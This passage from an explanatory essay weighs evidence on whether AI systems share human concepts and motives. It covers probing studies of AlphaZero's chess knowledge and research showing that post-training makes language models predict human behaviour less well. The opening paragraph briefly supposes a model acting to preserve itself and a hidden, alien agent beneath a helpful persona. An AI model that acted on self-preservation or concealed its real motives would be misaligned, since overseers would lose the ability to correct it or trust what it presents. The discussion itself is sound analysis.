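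If a model acts to preserve itself, its behaviour alone can't show where that motive came from. Nearly every character in human writing would rather live than die, so a model might carry that preference into all its roles even if selection never favoured it. Imitation can also hide unfamiliar motives. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses the possibility that beneath the helpful character a model presents there is an agent whose psychology could be "alien or inscrutable". Ordinary conversation can't confirm or refute this hypothesis. The evidence on motives is therefore much weaker than the evidence on representations or errors, and it is not enough to say firmly whether today's models want what people want.

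### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a cleaner test of convergence because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Any human chess ideas it uses therefore can't have come from human play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a concept from a layer's numbers. If a weighted sum of a few of those numbers reliably indicates whether the opponent's queen is open to capture, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. They found many human concepts, including threats of checkmate. The probes also predicted the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gave to a position, accounting for more than three quarters of the score's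 variation.

Human beginners at chess learn early what each piece is worth. When researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone, the weight for each piece settled close to its conventional value. The network came to rely on piece values first, and on king safety and piece mobility only later. Its concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

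AlphaZero's openings developed in a less human way. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal weight and narrowed them down to the equivalent of seven or eight equally likely ones. Human players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares in the earliest recorded games, and they branched out over the next five centuries. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed in detail. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs preferred the traditional reply for Black and two preferred the Berlin defence. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory. AlphaZero's training thus resembled the replays with bacteria, in which the bacteria mostly improved in the same direction through different mutations.

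In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human play, and used them to teach four grandmasters. Each player tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. With four players and no comparison group, practice could explain some of the gain. But if the result holds, people can learn some concepts from a machine that are new to them, which counts against the strongest form of the alien view, that we couldn't make sense of such minds at all.

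A different chess network seems to move away from human concepts as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as alien. McGrath and colleagues saw similar drops for some concepts in AlphaZero, but suggested that the network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

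### How far one board game generalizes

People gave chess fixed rules and an exact definition of success. A queen is worth more than a pawn because the rules let it reach more squares, so any strong player should discover this. But a player can master chess without discovering fairness or the idea of a promise. AlphaZero's similarity to human players is therefore good evidence that a shared problem can produce shared concepts, but it doesn't show how many of our other concepts arose that way.

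Probing is also biased towards finding similarities with human cognition. McGrath and colleagues started from a list of human concepts and checked whether each was present in AlphaZero, so they could not measure what share of its knowledge was missing from the list. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with a concept, and finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

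Skill may not even generalize across versions of chess. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays standard chess at grandmaster level but falls towards amateur level at Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. So even if its standard games show human concepts, it may not apply them in Chess960.

Like other chess programs, AlphaZero provides almost no evidence about motives. A system that learned to trade or negotiate without human examples would be far more informative.

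### Training with less human writing

Language models first learn from human text, in a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Developers then post-train the base model to follow instructions or solve problems, often by letting it try many answers and rewarding the good ones. If models think like people because they learned from human text, post-training should make them think less like people.

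*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict human behavior, using records of psychology experiments in which 208,021 people gave almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed a key to say whether a string of letters was an English word, and one person rejected "seaplane". A model scores well if it gives a high probability to what people actually did, including mistakes like that one.

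Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the gap has grown in Qwen, a family of open models, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

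This is compatible with the finding that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer, because the two studies measure different things. A model can stop making a typical human mistake and still need more steps for harder problems. We would expect roughly this if models inherited our mistakes from our writing but came to spend more effort on hard problems because the problems require it. The evidence is only suggestive, because all these models started from human text and we can't tell from them what would happen without it.

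Training on model-written data may have a different effect. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned by copying the written reasoning of larger ones that had been trained by trial and error. The smaller models still wrote long chains of reasoning, but the correlation between the length of those chains and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. They had apparently learned to imitate careful reasoning without learning when it is needed. If this is typical, a lineage of models that mostly learned from its predecessors' output could keep a human style after losing some of the human-like behaviour behind it. One experiment can't establish that, and later generations might recover the behaviour if they were rewarded for it.

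The drift away from people isn't inevitable either. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained further on human responses from psychology experiments. On experiments it hadn't seen, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations, which is more than the average loss from ordinary post-training. Developers can therefore make models more human-like if they select for it, but most customers want models that answer correctly even where people make mistakes.
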